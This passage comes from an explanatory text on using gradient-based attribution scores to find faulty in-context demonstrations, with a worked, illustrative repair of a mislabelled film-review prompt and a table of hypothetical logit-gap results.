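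The scores can be useful for closed models too. Removing demonstrations from GPT-3.5's prompts based on scores from Vicuna-7B made GPT-3.5 17.9 points more accurate on average than removing them at random. On SST-2, for instance, accuracy was 81.2% instead of 61.8%. Reordering the demonstrations by score raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points when three had wrong labels, but made almost no difference otherwise. These results are good evidence that the scores find bad demonstrations, but they do not show which demonstrations GPT-3.5 relied on, because a wrong label is likely to be unhelpful to any model.

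### A worked repair of the film prompt

Suppose that someone has mislabelled the third film review, "A gripping story, beautifully filmed", as "negative", and that the model now gives the same answer for the query about the superb cast. A repair could go as follows:

1. **Collect more queries.** Gather film reviews with known labels, half positive and half negative. Use some to look for the fault and hold the rest back.
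2. **Make the map.** Use the logit gap, "positive" minus "negative", as the output. Compute the gradient norm and gradient times input, and keep the scores for labels, reviews and format words separate.
3. **Read the high-scoring demonstrations in full.** As in the restaurant case, the error may be next to the highlighted text. Here, a strong negative score on the third label would be a reason to check its review.
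4. **Make the smallest plausible correction,** which is to change that label to "positive", and measure the gap again.
5. **Test other explanations.** The faulty prompt has three "negative" labels and one "positive", so the correction also evens out the labels. To separate the two effects, keep the label "negative" but replace the review with a real complaint. Also try deleting the demonstration, and making an unimportant edit elsewhere.

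The results for this query might look like this:

| Version of the prompt | Logit gap |
|---|---|
| Faulty | −0.8 |
| Third label corrected | 1.9 |
| Third label kept, review replaced with a complaint | 1.1 |
| Third demonstration deleted | 0.9 |
| "Two hours" changed to "Three hours" in the fourth review | −0.7 |

Correcting the label raises the gap by 2.7. Replacing the review raises it by 1.9 while leaving three "negative" labels in place, so the uneven labels can't be the main problem. The unimportant edit changes the gap by only 0.1, so both improvements are much larger than the effect of an arbitrary change.

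6. **Run the held-back queries.** A correction that merely makes the model answer "positive" more often would help with praise and hurt with complaints, so check both. Count the answers that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If nine improve and one gets worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.
7. **Check whether the map was worth making.** With four demonstrations, reading them all or erasing each in turn is quick enough. With a hundred, compare the demonstrations that the map ranks highest with the same number chosen at random, and see which set contains more edits that improve the held-back answers.
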